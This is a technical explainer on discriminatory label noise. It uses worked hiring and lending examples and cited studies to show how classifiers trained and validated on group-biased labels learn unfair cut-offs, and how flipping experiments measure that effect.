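# Discriminatory label noise: how models learn bias from past decisions and carry it to clean data

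## Biased labels, and how models are trained and tested on them

Discriminatory label noise is error in recorded outcomes that falls systematically on one demographic group. A machine learning model trained on past decisions treats each recorded outcome as correct, so it can learn these errors. In an invented example, a firm wants software to learn from its past hiring decisions which job applicants to invite. Its records cover 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 400 in each group were qualified for the job. The firm hired all 400 qualified men but only 280 of the qualified women, rejecting the other 120 for reasons unrelated to the work. It hired no unqualified applicants.

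Each file has features and a label. The features are the information the software may use, such as degrees, past employers and years of experience. The label is the outcome it learns to predict, here "hired" (positive) or "rejected" (negative). A classifier is a program that learns to sort cases into classes like these. The clean label is the one an applicant would have had without discrimination or group-specific mismeasurement. For 120 women, the label on file differs from the clean label and is called a biased label. The flip rate, ν, is the share of a group's truly positive examples that are recorded as negative. It is 30% (120 out of 400) for the women, who are the disadvantaged group here, and zero for the men, the advantaged group.

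A recruiter can produce biased labels without malice. In *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, Jiang and Nachum (2019) model the labeller as someone who tries to be accurate but has a bias, perhaps an unconscious one. In their model, the recorded labels are as close to the truth as that bias allows.

### Why a random split hides the error

A classifier can do well on the examples it learned from by memorising them, so developers hold some examples back. They shuffle the files and split them into three sets. The classifier learns from the training data. The developers compare versions and settings on the validation data, and they keep the test data for a final estimate of performance. If the firm puts 60% of its files in the first set and 20% in each of the others, the test data will hold about 400 people. About 80 of them will be qualified women, of whom about 24 will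 be labelled "rejected". The validation data will hold about 24 more such women. Shuffling spreads the labelling errors evenly across the three sets but removes none of them. In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) complain that researchers in fair machine learning routinely acknowledge biased labels when they design models and then forget them when they evaluate those models.

To see the damage, compare two idealised classifiers on the 400 test files. One reproduces the firm's decisions exactly. The other picks every qualified applicant and nobody else. Scored against the firm's own labels, the copy is 100% accurate and the better classifier only 94%, because each of the 24 wrongly rejected women counts as a mistake when it accepts her. Scored against clean labels, the two figures change places. A developer who has only the firm's archive will therefore choose the copy, and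 nothing in the validation or test scores will warn against it. That takes clean test data, meaning labels that somebody has corrected separately, for instance by having assessors reread the files without knowing the applicants' sex. (How near a real classifier comes to the copy depends on the flip rate and on how clearly the features mark out the qualified.)

Deleting the column for sex does not reliably remove discrimination from a model's predictions, because other columns can serve as proxy features, inputs such as a first name or a postcode from which group membership can be guessed. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, trained decision trees with and without the sex column. When the trees predicted high income from US census data, the difference between men's and women's rates of positive predictions was 16.48 percentage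 points with the column and 16.65 without it. On Dutch census data, deleting the column reduced the difference from 34.91 points to 17.92, which left about half of it in place.

### Which measures need labels

The true positive rate is the share of truly positive people whom the model predicts to be positive. The equal opportunity gap is the advantaged group's true positive rate minus the disadvantaged group's. Both are calculated from labels, so they change when the labels do. Demographic parity holds when the two groups receive positive predictions at equal rates. Checking it requires only the predictions and each person's group, not the labels.

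For the two idealised classifiers the numbers come out as follows.

| Measure on the 400 test files | Copies the firm's decisions | Picks exactly the qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, recorded labels | 100% | 94% |
| Accuracy, clean labels | 94% | 100% |
| Equal opportunity gap, recorded labels | 0 points | 0 points |
| Equal opportunity gap, clean labels | 30 points | 0 points |
| Men's minus women's rate of positive predictions | 12 points | 0 points |

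On clean labels, the copy accepts 80 of 80 qualified men (a true positive rate of 100%) and 56 of 80 qualified women (70%). On the recorded labels, the 24 qualified women it rejected are left out of the calculation because the records do not count them as positive, so the gap disappears. An auditor who computed equal opportunity from the firm's records would pass both classifiers.

Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, construct an example of the same problem. One group has clean labels, while a quarter of the other group's labels are wrong, in both directions. A classifier forced to have equal true positive rates on the recorded labels reaches 50% in each group. Measured on the clean labels, its true positive rate is 50% for the group with accurate records and about 67% for the group with faulty ones. Equalizing the rates on the recorded labels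 therefore puts the group with accurate records at a disadvantage.

Demographic parity escapes this problem because it is calculated without labels. Legast, Calders and Fouss (2025), in *No evaluation without fair representation*, scored many models on biased and unbiased versions of the same test data. Label bias distorted accuracy and the measures that compare error rates, but it did not change the parity measure. Parity's weakness is that it doesn't depend on who within each group gets the positive predictions. Fish, Kun and Lelkes (2016), in *A Confidence-Based Approach for Balancing Fairness and Accuracy*, compare achieving it carelessly to closing a wage gap by giving a raise to a random group of women. The firm could reach parity by inviting 24 unqualified women from the test files while still rejecting the 24 qualified ones.

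### Kinds of label noise, and selection bias

Wrong labels are common in machine learning, and most research on them does not concern discrimination. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) separates errors that ignore an example's features from errors that depend on them. It credits a detailed taxonomy to Frénay and Verleysen. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) divides errors in much the same way. Under random label noise, every example is equally likely to be mislabeled. Under class-dependent noise, the chance of an error depends on the true label, so positives might be mislabeled more often than negatives. Under instance-dependent noise, the chance also varies with the features, as when annotators mislabel blurry photographs more often than sharp ones.

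Discriminatory noise varies with group membership. Wang and colleagues give each combination of true class and group its own error rate, and they cite research that suggests such differences are real: employers' judgements of a résumé vary with the ethnic origin that the applicant's name suggests, and evaluations of mathematical aptitude in primary school differ in accuracy between girls and boys. Group-dependent noise is formally a kind of instance-dependent noise, if one treats the group as a feature. It deserves separate treatment because of what it does to comparisons between groups. Suppose the firm's archive contained exactly 120 wrong labels in each of three scenarios:

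| Kind of noise | Qualified men marked "rejected" | Qualified women marked "rejected" | Unqualified people marked "hired" | Recorded hiring rate, men | Recorded hiring rate, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random: 6% of all labels flip | 24 | 24 | 72 | 41.2% | 41.2% |
| Class-dependent: 15% of the qualified flip | 60 | 60 | 0 | 34% | 34% |
| Group-dependent: 30% of qualified women flip | 0 | 120 | 0 | 40% | 28% |

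The archive is 94% correct every time, but only the group-dependent errors create a difference between men and women for a classifier to learn. Label errors whose rate or direction depends on group membership are called label bias. These errors can also favour a group. In *Label Bias, Label Shift*, Brown and Dai (2020) model label bias with two rates, one for positives in the disadvantaged group that turn negative and one for negatives in the advantaged group that turn positive. They show that most earlier models allowed only one of these rates or set them equal.

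Label bias changes the outcomes recorded for people in the dataset, while selection bias changes who is in it. If the firm had hired fairly but then lost the files of 120 qualified women, every remaining label would be right, but only 280 of the 880 women on file, about 32%, would count as qualified. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) gives a real example of each bias. The example of label bias is a US health-care algorithm that used the cost of a patient's care as a measure of need. Less money had been spent on Black patients with the same needs, so the label understated how ill they were. The example of selection bias is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax administration built a system for choosing whom to audit from data that relied heavily on tips from citizens. Favier and colleagues consider it plausible, though not established, that citizens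 reported people of foreign nationality more readily than Dutch people who had done the same thing, which would leave too many foreign fraudsters and too few Dutch ones in the data.

Selection bias and label bias are harder to tell apart than their definitions suggest. Dutch fraudsters whom nobody reported are a case of selection bias if they are missing from the data, and of label bias if they are included but marked as honest. Selection bias can also make a group look better than it is. Legast and colleagues mention fields that people regard as male, where women with weaker qualifications are less likely to apply than similarly qualified men, so the women in the data are unusually well qualified.

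### Where the idea came from

By 2009, researchers were already worried that classifiers would inherit prejudice from their training data. In *Classifying without discriminating*, published that year, Kamiran and Calders proposed "massaging" a dataset by changing a few labels before training so that the groups have equal rates of positive labels. Their longer 2011 paper starts from an employment bureau whose records favour white men for senior board positions. In its example of ten applicants, four of the five men and two of the five women were accepted, a difference of 40 percentage points. Changing one woman's label to accepted and one man's to rejected brings the difference to zero.

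Kamiran and Calders altered only the training data, however, and scored the results against the original records. They conceded that insisting on high accuracy "may be debatable" when the labels come from a biased process. They kept accuracy as a measure because any alternative would require assumptions about which people the records had mislabelled, and would favour algorithms built on the same assumptions. That is a fair defence, but the choice meant that their experiments counted a prediction as an error whenever it corrected a biased label.

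Since real datasets came without unbiased labels, Fish and colleagues (2016) took the existing labels as the truth and added the bias themselves. They gave every person a random two-valued attribute unrelated to the outcome, treated people with one of its values as the protected group, and flipped each of that group's positive labels to negative with a probability of 20%. They then trained a classifier on the altered labels and measured the share of the protected group's original positives it got right, which they called "resilience to random bias". On US census data, this share was 46% for logistic regression, 44% for AdaBoost (a method that combines many simple rules) and 27% for a support vector machine. These figures are hard to interpret, because high incomes are difficult to predict even from clean labels and the results include no run with zero flips for comparison. Injecting a known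 bias, training on the altered labels and testing on the original ones is still the standard experiment in the field.

### Equal base rates, and what counts as clean

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) describes the gap between records and reality in general terms. It distinguishes a construct space, which holds the qualities a decision should rest on, from an observed space, which holds what was measured, and a decision space, which holds the outcomes. For example, a college may care about an applicant's perseverance but have only a questionnaire score. Random error between the construct and observed spaces is a familiar problem with standard statistical treatments, but error that distorts groups differently is not. Nobody can inspect the construct space, so anyone designing a decision procedure has to assume something about it. One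 option, "what you see is what you get", is to trust the measurements. The other, "we're all equal", is to assume that the groups are nearly alike in the qualities that matter, so large differences in the records must come from how those qualities were measured.

Applied to labels, the second option becomes the equal-base-rates assumption that both groups have the same share of clean positive labels. It does not require the groups to have the same features, or to reach the positive label by the same route. (Favier and colleagues use the phrase "we're all equal" differently, to mean that two people with identical features have the same chance of a positive label whatever their group.) Brown and Dai describe equal base rates as a key assumption in most current work on label bias. The invented firm hired 28% of women and 40% of men, but its records alone are not enough to calculate the flip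 rate, which also depends on how many women were qualified. If the men's labels are right, the flip rate is 30% if 40% of the women were qualified too, 20% if 35% were, and zero if 28% were.

The assumption looks wrong in some cases. Kamiran and Calders describe a bank whose customers can sometimes rely on their families to keep up mortgage payments after losing a job. If that support is more common in one ethnic group, repayment rates will differ between groups even though every label is accurate. Treating the difference as label error would put false labels into a correct dataset. The bank may still have legal and moral reasons not to act on ethnicity, as Kamiran and Calders insist, but those reasons do not depend on the labels being wrong.

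Better measurement cannot always establish the clean label, because the label can depend on what the decision is meant to achieve. Friedler and colleagues point out that a college could aim to admit applicants by what they have achieved so far, by the potential they were born with, or so as to even out differences of social class, and that each aim implies a different set of ideal inputs. They add that "we're all equal" can be a belief about the groups or a decision to treat them as equal because their circumstances were not of their choosing; the mathematics is the same either way. The firm faces a smaller version of this choice. Suppose the 120 rejected women had all taken several years out of work to raise children. All 120 rejections are errors if "qualified" means able to do the job, but none are if it means having ten years of unbroken experience. The people who wrote that requirement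 decided which labels count as errors before anyone trained a model.

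## Theory: why a model learns the bias, and why biased validation data rewards it

Features rarely settle whether someone is qualified. Among applicants with the same degree and the same years of experience, some can do the job and some cannot, so the most a classifier can get from a file is a probability. Let η be the probability that a person with given features is truly positive. The rule that makes the fewest errors on clean labels predicts "positive" when η is above 1/2 and "negative" otherwise. (The literature calls this rule the Bayes classifier.)

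Suppose that past decision-makers turned a share ν of the disadvantaged group's true positives into negatives, striking at random among them, and got every other label right. A member of that group has a positive label on file only if the person was truly positive and also escaped the flip. The probability of that is (1 − ν)η. A classifier trained on the files estimates this recorded probability instead of η, and it predicts "positive" when the estimate is above 1/2, which means when

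η > 1 / (2(1 − ν)).

At a flip rate of 0.2, a member of the disadvantaged group needs a 62.5% chance of being truly positive before the classifier accepts them. At 0.4 the figure is 83.3%, and at 0.5 or more nobody qualifies, because no probability exceeds 1. The advantaged group's cut-off stays at 50% throughout. Turned round, the inequality gives the flip rate at which a person with a given η loses a positive prediction:

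| True probability of being positive, η | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate at which the prediction turns negative | 9% | 17% | 29% | 37.5% | 44% | 50% |

The damage therefore depends on how many people have an η between 1/2 and the new cut-off. If the features perfectly separated the qualified from the unqualified, every η would be 0 or 1, and flip rates below 50% would change no predictions.

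*Learning with Noisy Labels*, by Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, gives the general formula for errors in both directions. If labellers also mark a fraction *a* of true negatives as positive, the cut-off becomes (1/2 − *a*) / (1 − ν − *a*). Errors that favour a group lower its cut-off, to 37.5% when ν = 0 and *a* = 0.2. *Mitigating Label Bias in Machine Learning*, by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), notes that Wick and colleagues flip the disadvantaged group's positives and the advantaged group's negatives at the same rate. At a rate of 20%, the cut-off is 62.5% for the disadvantaged group and 37.5% for the advantaged group.

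### Random errors, and the limits of more data

When ν and a are equal and below 1/2, the formula gives a cut-off of 1/2, so random label noise does not change the best rule. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015) writes the recorded probability in this case as (1 − 2ρ)η + ρ, where ρ is the noise rate. With 30% of labels wrong, a true probability of 80% becomes 62% and 20% becomes 38%. Both move towards 50% without crossing it. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) describes the result as well known for two classes and extends it to deep neural networks.

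Under random noise, more data helps. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with eight possible inputs and a one-in-four chance that any label is wrong. In this example, a classifier that fits eight training examples perfectly also fits the wrong labels, and is 75% accurate on clean labels. With 32 examples, the correct labels outnumber the wrong ones at each input, and clean accuracy reaches 100%.

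This tolerance has limits when a model can draw only certain kinds of boundary. In *Classification with imperfect training labels*, Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018) simulated two overlapping classes, one nine times as common as the other, and flipped 30% of the training labels at random. The lowest possible error rate was 7.0%. Nearest-neighbour classifiers and support vector machines came close to it as the training set grew, but linear discriminant analysis, which fits one bell curve to each class, did not. Cannings and colleagues prove that linear discriminant analysis almost never recovers fully from such random flipping unless the two classes are equally common.

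One-sided flips are harder to overcome because they can make the wrong label the majority. If 80% of a certain type of candidate are truly positive, but 40% of those positives are recorded as negative, only 48% of these candidates are labeled positive. A developer who collects ten times as many files gets a more precise estimate of that 48%, and the classifier rejects these candidates with more confidence.

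The records alone are not even enough to tell whether any labels were flipped. Recorded rates of 48% for one type of candidate and 6% for another fit true rates of 80% and 10% with a flip rate of 40% just as well as they fit true rates of 48% and 6% with no flips. The best rule accepts the first type of candidate in the first case and rejects it in the second. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) proves that, without knowledge of the noise, the best rule can be learned only when there are two equally common classes. The equal-base-rates assumption can settle which case holds, as it did for the invented firm, provided the advantaged group's labels are right.

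### A worked example, and the tipping point

Take two groups of 1,000 people each. In both, the features mark out 400 strong candidates, of whom 80% are truly positive, and 600 weak ones, of whom 10% are. Labellers flip 40% of the true positives in the disadvantaged group only, so its records look like this:

| Disadvantaged group | People | Truly positive | Recorded as positive |
|---|---|---|---|
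| Strong | 400 | 320 (80%) | 192 (48%) |
| Weak | 600 | 60 (10%) | 36 (6%) |

The faithful rule accepts the strong candidates in both groups. A classifier that knows each person's group and minimises errors on the recorded labels accepts the strong candidates in the advantaged group but rejects everyone in the disadvantaged group, because even the strong candidates in that group are recorded as positive slightly less than half the time.

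| Accuracy | Faithful rule | Rule learned from biased labels |
|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged group, biased labels | 75.6% | 77.2% |
| Disadvantaged group, clean labels | 86% | 62% |
| Both groups, biased labels | 80.8% | 81.6% |
| Both groups, clean labels | 86% | 74% |

The learned rule scores 0.8 percentage points higher than the faithful rule on the biased labels but 12 points lower on the clean ones. It rejects all 320 qualified people whom the faithful rule would have accepted.

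A slightly lower flip rate would not have harmed these decisions. At 37%, the strong candidates are recorded as positive 50.4% of the time, and the learned rule is the faithful one. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) describes this kind of tipping point. In its model, the best rule puts the same share of each group on its positive side, and everyone's true label has the same probability, e, of disagreeing with the rule. (The paper writes this probability as η, which has another meaning here.) On the positive side of the line, a share 1 − e of people are truly positive, and a share (1 − e)(1 − ν) are still recorded as positive after the flips. Once that second share falls below half, recorded negatives outnumber recorded positives on both sides of the line, and the rule with the fewest recorded errors rejects everyone in the group whose labels were flipped. The threshold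 is a flip rate of 37.5% when e = 0.2, as in the worked example, and 25% when e = 1/3.

Blum and Stangl assume unlimited data, so the result does not depend on small samples. They also compare flipping positives with removing them from the dataset, a form of selection bias. Flipping is worse because it adds a negative as well as taking away a positive. By the same arithmetic, with e = 1/3, more than half of the disadvantaged group's positives would have to be removed to reach the tipping point, compared with just over a quarter if they were flipped.

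The collapse is sudden partly because there are only two kinds of candidate. In a population with a smooth range of probabilities, the rising cut-off excludes people gradually. Liao and Naghizadeh (2022) analyse that case in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*. In their model, a higher score means a higher chance of being qualified, and the firm gains from each qualified person it accepts and loses from each unqualified one. They prove that understating the disadvantaged group's chances raises that group's cut-off, leaves the other group's unchanged and always costs the firm money. They conclude that if the disadvantaged group is small, the firm loses little and has less reason to pay for better data.

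The firm's best cut-off in their model also need not be 1/2. If a bad loan costs four times what a good one earns, a lender should accept only people with at least an 80% chance of repaying. Flipping 10% of a group's positives to negatives raises the true chance its members need to 89%, and flipping 20% raises it to 100%. Liao and Naghizadeh found a similar effect in US credit-score data. They treated the repayment rates in the data as the truth, artificially lowered those of Black borrowers and worked out the most profitable rule. That rule excluded the Black group entirely, even at relatively low levels of bias.

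### What happens during validation

Clean validation data would expose the learned rule in the worked example at once. Biased validation data favours it, and the size of the advantage can be calculated. Let π be the share of the disadvantaged group that is truly positive. The flipped labels then make up a share νπ of the group, and they are the only ones on which biased and clean accuracy can differ. On those labels, as in the invented firm's files, accepting a qualified person counts as an error and rejecting one counts as correct. If the flips strike true positives at random, the model accepts flipped people at its ordinary true positive rate, so for the disadvantaged group

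biased accuracy = clean accuracy + νπ(1 − 2 × true positive rate).

In the example, π is 0.38 and νπ is 0.152. The faithful rule has a true positive rate of 84.2%, so measuring it on the biased labels lowers its accuracy by 10.4 points, from 86% to 75.6%. The learned rule has a true positive rate of zero, so its accuracy rises by the full 15.2 points, from 62% to 77.2%. Any model that identifies more than half of the group's qualified people scores lower on the biased labels than on the correct ones, and any model that identifies fewer than half scores higher.

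Subtracting one model's equation from another's gives the condition for a wrong choice. Biased validation data favours the more biased of two models whenever

loss of clean accuracy < 2νπ × loss of true positive rate.

Here the learned rule loses 24 points of clean accuracy in the disadvantaged group, and the right-hand side is 0.304 × 84.2 = 25.6 points, so the learned rule wins by 1.6 points. If the models treat the advantaged group alike, its size does not affect which one wins. The condition applies wherever a developer picks the model with the highest validation score. This includes tuning settings, choosing between types of model, and early stopping, in which training ends when the validation score stops improving and the developer keeps the best version so far.

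A larger validation set makes the wrong choice more likely. The two rules in the example disagree only about strong candidates in the disadvantaged group, a fifth of all files, and the biased labels match the learned rule on 52% of those. Chance matters a great deal in a validation set of 400 files, and the learned rule scores higher about 60% of the time. With 20,000 files, it scores higher more than 99% of the time.

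The same problem affects a remedy that Natarajan and colleagues propose for known error rates. It amounts to accepting people whose recorded probability is above (1 − ν)/2, here 30%, which would restore the faithful rule. They add that a developer who doesn't know the rates can find the right setting by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the data for scoring. But if the held-out labels contain the same flips and the score is plain accuracy, the uncorrected 50% threshold scores best.

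Research on ordinary label noise often concludes that noisy validation labels can still identify the better model. Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, show that with two classes and random noise at rate ρ, the error rate on noisy labels is (1 − 2ρ) times the clean error rate, plus ρ. At ρ = 0.3, models with clean error rates of 10% and 20% have noisy error rates of 34% and 38%, so the gap shrinks but the ranking stays the same. They also prove that the only noise that preserves the ranking for all data and models is uniform, symmetric noise that leaves the correct class the most common. In one of their examples of asymmetric noise, choosing a decision tree's depth by its accuracy on noisy validation labels gave a tree whose clean accuracy was 18% below that of the best depth.

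Yet when Toner and Storkey trained neural networks on ten noisy image datasets, several of them with asymmetric noise, using noisy validation labels to decide when to stop training worked about as well as using clean ones in 93% of the settings they tried. This is evidence against assuming that biased validation data always misleads. However, the result depends on a condition they call class preservation, which means that the most likely recorded label for every input is the same as the most likely true one. In their tests, the two methods gave matching results until the noise broke this condition, and diverged immediately afterwards. Photographs of clothes or handwritten digits leave little doubt about the right label, so the condition can hold even with a lot of noise. It fails for the strong candidates in the worked example, because the bias lowers their rate of positive labels from 80%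 to 48%.

Chen and colleagues' proof that noisy validation is reliable has a similar limit. It covers errors that depend only on the true class, as long as correct labels remain the most common in each class, and it requires a classifier that would be perfect on clean labels. They call the case where the features leave some doubt about the true label "trivial" and set it aside, although it is the normal case in hiring or lending.

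True positive rates are more reliable than accuracy when labels are biased. Random flips remove the same share of the disadvantaged group's positives whether or not the faithful rule accepts them, so the rule's true positive rate is 84.2% both on the records (192 of 228) and in truth (320 of 380). An auditor who compared the groups' true positive rates would therefore detect the learned rule's bias even on biased labels. Blum and Stangl build on this fact to prove that, under certain conditions, requiring equal true positive rates in training restores the best rule. False positive rates, the share of negatives that a model accepts, are less reliable. The faithful rule accepts 12.9% of the truly negative people in each group, but on the records the figure for the disadvantaged group is 26.9%. An auditor who relied on this measure would wrongly conclude that the rule was too lenient towards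 that group. As Liao and Naghizadeh also found, equalising false positive rates on biased data makes them unequal on clean data.

### Hiding the group, and the role of proxies

The learned rule depends on group membership. If the developer deletes the group column and no other feature reveals the group, the classifier has to treat all 800 strong candidates alike. Of these, 512 are labeled positive (320 in the advantaged group and 192 in the disadvantaged group). Because that is 64%, more than half, the classifier accepts them all, and the error disappears even though no one has corrected a label.

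Hiding the group works here because the same features mean the same thing in both groups. Blum and Stangl point out that if one rule is best for both groups, a developer can learn it from the advantaged group's data. They assume that the best rules may differ, for instance because the same test score indicates different ability in people who went to different schools. If the rules do differ, a single rule will be less accurate for at least one group than that group's own best rule.

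Also, a developer who keeps whatever features improve the validation score will keep the group column. On biased labels, the model with the column scores 81.6% and the model without it scores 80.8%.

Suppose the data also include a two-valued proxy feature, such as type of school, that indicates a person's group correctly with probability q and is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. Among strong candidates whose proxy indicates the disadvantaged group, a share q belongs to it, so the recorded positive rate is 0.48q + 0.8(1 − q), or 0.8 − 0.32q. This rate falls below one half only when q exceeds 0.9375. A proxy that is right 90% of the time therefore changes no decisions in this example. If it is right 95% of the time, the classifier rejects 380 of the 400 strong candidates in the disadvantaged group, as well as 20 strong candidates in the advantaged group whose proxy is wrong.

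Two things make this less reassuring than it sounds. The first is that proxies combine. Suppose that there are two, each right 85% of the time and each wrong independently of the other. Neither is enough alone. But when both point to the disadvantaged group they are right 97% of the time, and this happens for 72% of its members. The classifier then rejects 289 of that group's 400 strong candidates and 9 of the other group's. Real files contain many more than two such features, which may be why deleting the sex column made no difference in Kamiran and Calders' US census data. (Experiments with flipped labels have since measured the effect of proxies directly.)

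A proxy also lowers scores long before it is accurate enough to change yes-or-no decisions. With one proxy that is right 75% of the time, strong candidates score 56% if it points to the disadvantaged group and 72% if it points to the other. A yes-or-no rule with a 50% threshold accepts them all. But an employer with only 400 places who takes the highest scores first will fill them with the candidates who score 72%, of whom 300 are from the advantaged group and 100 from the disadvantaged group. In this example, any proxy that is right more than half the time affects such a ranking.

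### When flips depend on features

So far, every true positive in the disadvantaged group has had the same chance of a wrong label, but real decision-makers are likely to be more selective. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) lets both error rates vary with a person's features. For each set of features, the probability of a recorded positive is then the chance of being truly positive and keeping the label, plus the chance of being truly negative and gaining a positive one. With one-sided flips, the cut-off is still 1 / (2(1 − ν)), but ν is now the flip rate for people with those particular features rather than the group average.

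Menon and colleagues also show that error rates can vary widely between people without changing the best rule, provided that the rates stay below half and that positives and negatives with the same features are equally likely to be mislabeled. Suppose that 40% of labels are wrong in one group and 5% in the other, equally in both directions. The best cut-off is still 50% for both groups. Unequal error rates are therefore not enough to bias a yes-or-no rule set at 50%; errors must also be more likely in one direction. This result holds only for a cut-off of 50%. In the same example, applicants with a true probability of 80% have a recorded probability of 56% in the first group and 77% in the second, so a lender with a cut-off of 70% would refuse those in the first group and accept those in the second.

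Flips that follow a recognisable pattern cause the most trouble for validation. In the worked example, if half of the disadvantaged group's strong candidates took a career break, and labellers flip 80% of the true positives among them and none among the other strong candidates, the flip rate for strong candidates as a whole is still 40%. Nothing changes for the weak ones. Of the 200 strong candidates with a break, 16% are now labelled positive, compared with 80% of the 200 without one, so the classifier rejects those with a break and accepts those without.

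| Disadvantaged group | Faithful rule | Learned rule, random flips | Learned rule, flips tied to career breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, biased labels | 75.6% | 77.2% | 89.2% |
| Accuracy, clean labels | 86% | 62% | 74% |
| True positive rate, biased labels | 84.2% | 0% | 70.2% |
| True positive rate, clean labels | 84.2% | 0% | 42.1% |

The new rule does less harm than rejecting everyone, but it scores 13.6 points higher than the faithful rule on the biased validation data, compared with 1.6 points higher for rejecting everyone. The accuracy formula still works if we replace the true positive rate in its last term with the share of people with flipped labels whom the model accepts. A model that has learned the pattern accepts few of those people, so it gets nearly all of the bonus while still accepting many other qualified people.

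The check on true positive rates also weakens. The gap between the groups is 42 points on clean labels but only 14 on the records, because most of the qualified people whom the model rejects are recorded as unqualified. In the extreme case, the features predict every flip and the recorded gap is zero, as it was for the invented firm when its classifier copied past decisions exactly. Wick and colleagues illustrate this case with a disc cut into two slices, one positive and one negative. Biased labellers mark part of the positive slice as negative. A learner then finds the smaller positive slice that remains, which fits the biased labels well but the true labels much less well.

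How flips depend on features also affects whether a model can rank people correctly when its cut-off is wrong. If the flip rate is the same throughout a group, the recorded probabilities are the true ones scaled down. The group's members stay in the right order, and a lower cut-off for that group would correct the decisions. Menon and colleagues prove that the order is also preserved under a broad class of flips that are most common in doubtful cases, as when a prejudiced reviewer turns down borderline applicants but can't reject outstanding ones. The order can change when flips are most common among the strongest candidates. If reviewers flip half of the positives among people with a true probability of 90%, and a tenth among people at 60%, the records show 45% for the first set and 54% for the second, so any cut-off that accepts the stronger candidates also accepts the weaker ones.

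## Experiments that flip labels for one group and test on clean data

The arithmetic above takes the true probabilities as given, and usually assumes that the classifier knows each person's group. Flipping experiments like the one by Fish and colleagues need neither assumption. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, ran such experiments on five tabular datasets and two collections of medical images. They analysed one dataset twice, by gender and by marital status, which makes eight comparisons. In each, they turned a share of the disadvantaged group's positives into negatives in the training and validation data, left the test data untouched and repeated the run ten times. (Wick and colleagues and Legast and colleagues, in related experiments, also scored their models on the biased labels.)

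The group column was never an input to the models, so they could learn a group-specific error only through proxy features. To measure how strong the proxies were, Ceccon and colleagues trained a second classifier to predict the group from the same features and calculated its AUC. The AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a random member of one group above a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means the features separate the groups perfectly.

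The table shows the equal opportunity gap on clean test data, in percentage points. The models are neural networks for the image data and logistic regression for the other datasets. Adult and Folktables come from US census surveys, and COMPAS contains records of US defendants.

| Dataset (disadvantaged group) | Positive label | Proxy strength (AUC) | Gap, no flips | Gap, 20% flipped | Gap, 100% flipped |
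|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (women) | Disease present | 0.998 | 1 | 9 | 48 |
| Adult (unmarried people) | High income | 0.989 | 36 | 43 | 63 |
| Crime (non-white communities) | Low violent crime | 0.985 | 33 | 39 | 67 |
| Adult (women) | High income | 0.935 | 8 | 21 | 55 |
| Skin photographs (dark skin) | Tumour present | 0.895 | 9 | 16 | 28 |
| German credit (aged 25 or under) | Good credit risk | 0.794 | 7 | 10 | 25 |
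| COMPAS (African-American defendants) | No reoffence | 0.694 | 17 | 21 | 15 |
| Folktables (non-white people) | Employed | 0.682 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

On the Adult dataset, flipping 20% of women's positive labels reduced the true positive rate for women from 53% to 40%, while the rate for men stayed at 61%. Flipping all of them reduced the rate for women to 5%. The X-ray network's detection rate for women with disease fell from 44% to 3%.

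In these experiments, "clean" means only that nobody added errors to the test labels. Ceccon and colleagues explain in a footnote that their "unbiased" test sets are random samples of the original data. Those data may already be biased. Whether a COMPAS defendant counts as a reoffender depends on whom the police caught, and software extracted the X-ray labels from radiologists' reports. If 10% of a group's positives were already mislabeled in the original records, flipping 20% of the rest would bring the total to 28%. The experiments therefore measure the effect of adding errors to an unknown starting amount. The large gaps that appear without any flips, such as the 36 points between married and unmarried people, could come from earlier label bias, real differences or both.

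### Strong proxies concentrate the harm, weak ones spread it

A model can apply the false labels to one group alone when the features reveal who belongs to it, but the errors affect everyone when the features reveal little about group membership. Flipping all the positives of African-American defendants in COMPAS cut their true positive rate from 68% to 7%. It also cut the rate for white defendants, whose labels were unchanged, from 85% to 22%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, fell from 67% to 55%. A model that makes the same prediction for everyone scores 50%. One of the other models, a support vector machine, did this by predicting that every defendant would reoffend, which made its equal opportunity gap zero.

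These results contradict the paper's claim that unfairness grew with the flip rate across all experiments. For logistic regression on COMPAS, the gap was 17, 21, 21 and 15 points at flip rates of 0%, 20%, 80% and 100%, and none of the changes was statistically significant. In all eight comparisons, however, the disadvantaged group's true positive rate was lower with every positive label flipped than with none flipped.

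Flipping labels did much less damage on Folktables than on COMPAS, although the proxies are equally weak in both. The cut-off formula suggests that the size of the flipped group explains the difference. If the features don't predict group membership and relate to the true label in the same way in both groups, flipping a share *f* of the positives in a group that makes up a share *s* of the data works like a flip rate of *sf* for everyone. The cut-off becomes 1 / (2(1 − *sf*)). Non-white people make up 11% of the Folktables data, so flipping all their positives raises the common cut-off only to 56%. African-American defendants make up 40% of COMPAS by Ceccon and colleagues' count, which raises it to 83%. At a flip rate of 20%, the COMPAS cut-off would be only 54%, and balanced accuracy did not fall at that rate.

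On the German credit data, balanced accuracy even rose, from 66% to 70%. Most applicants in that dataset are good risks, and the model trained on the original labels accepted too many of the bad ones. Judging by their scores, that model recognised about 44% of the bad risks, while the stricter model trained on flipped labels recognised about 65%. The added strictness hurt good applicants aged 25 or under most. Their true positive rate fell from 82% to 54%, while that of older applicants fell from 89% to 79%.

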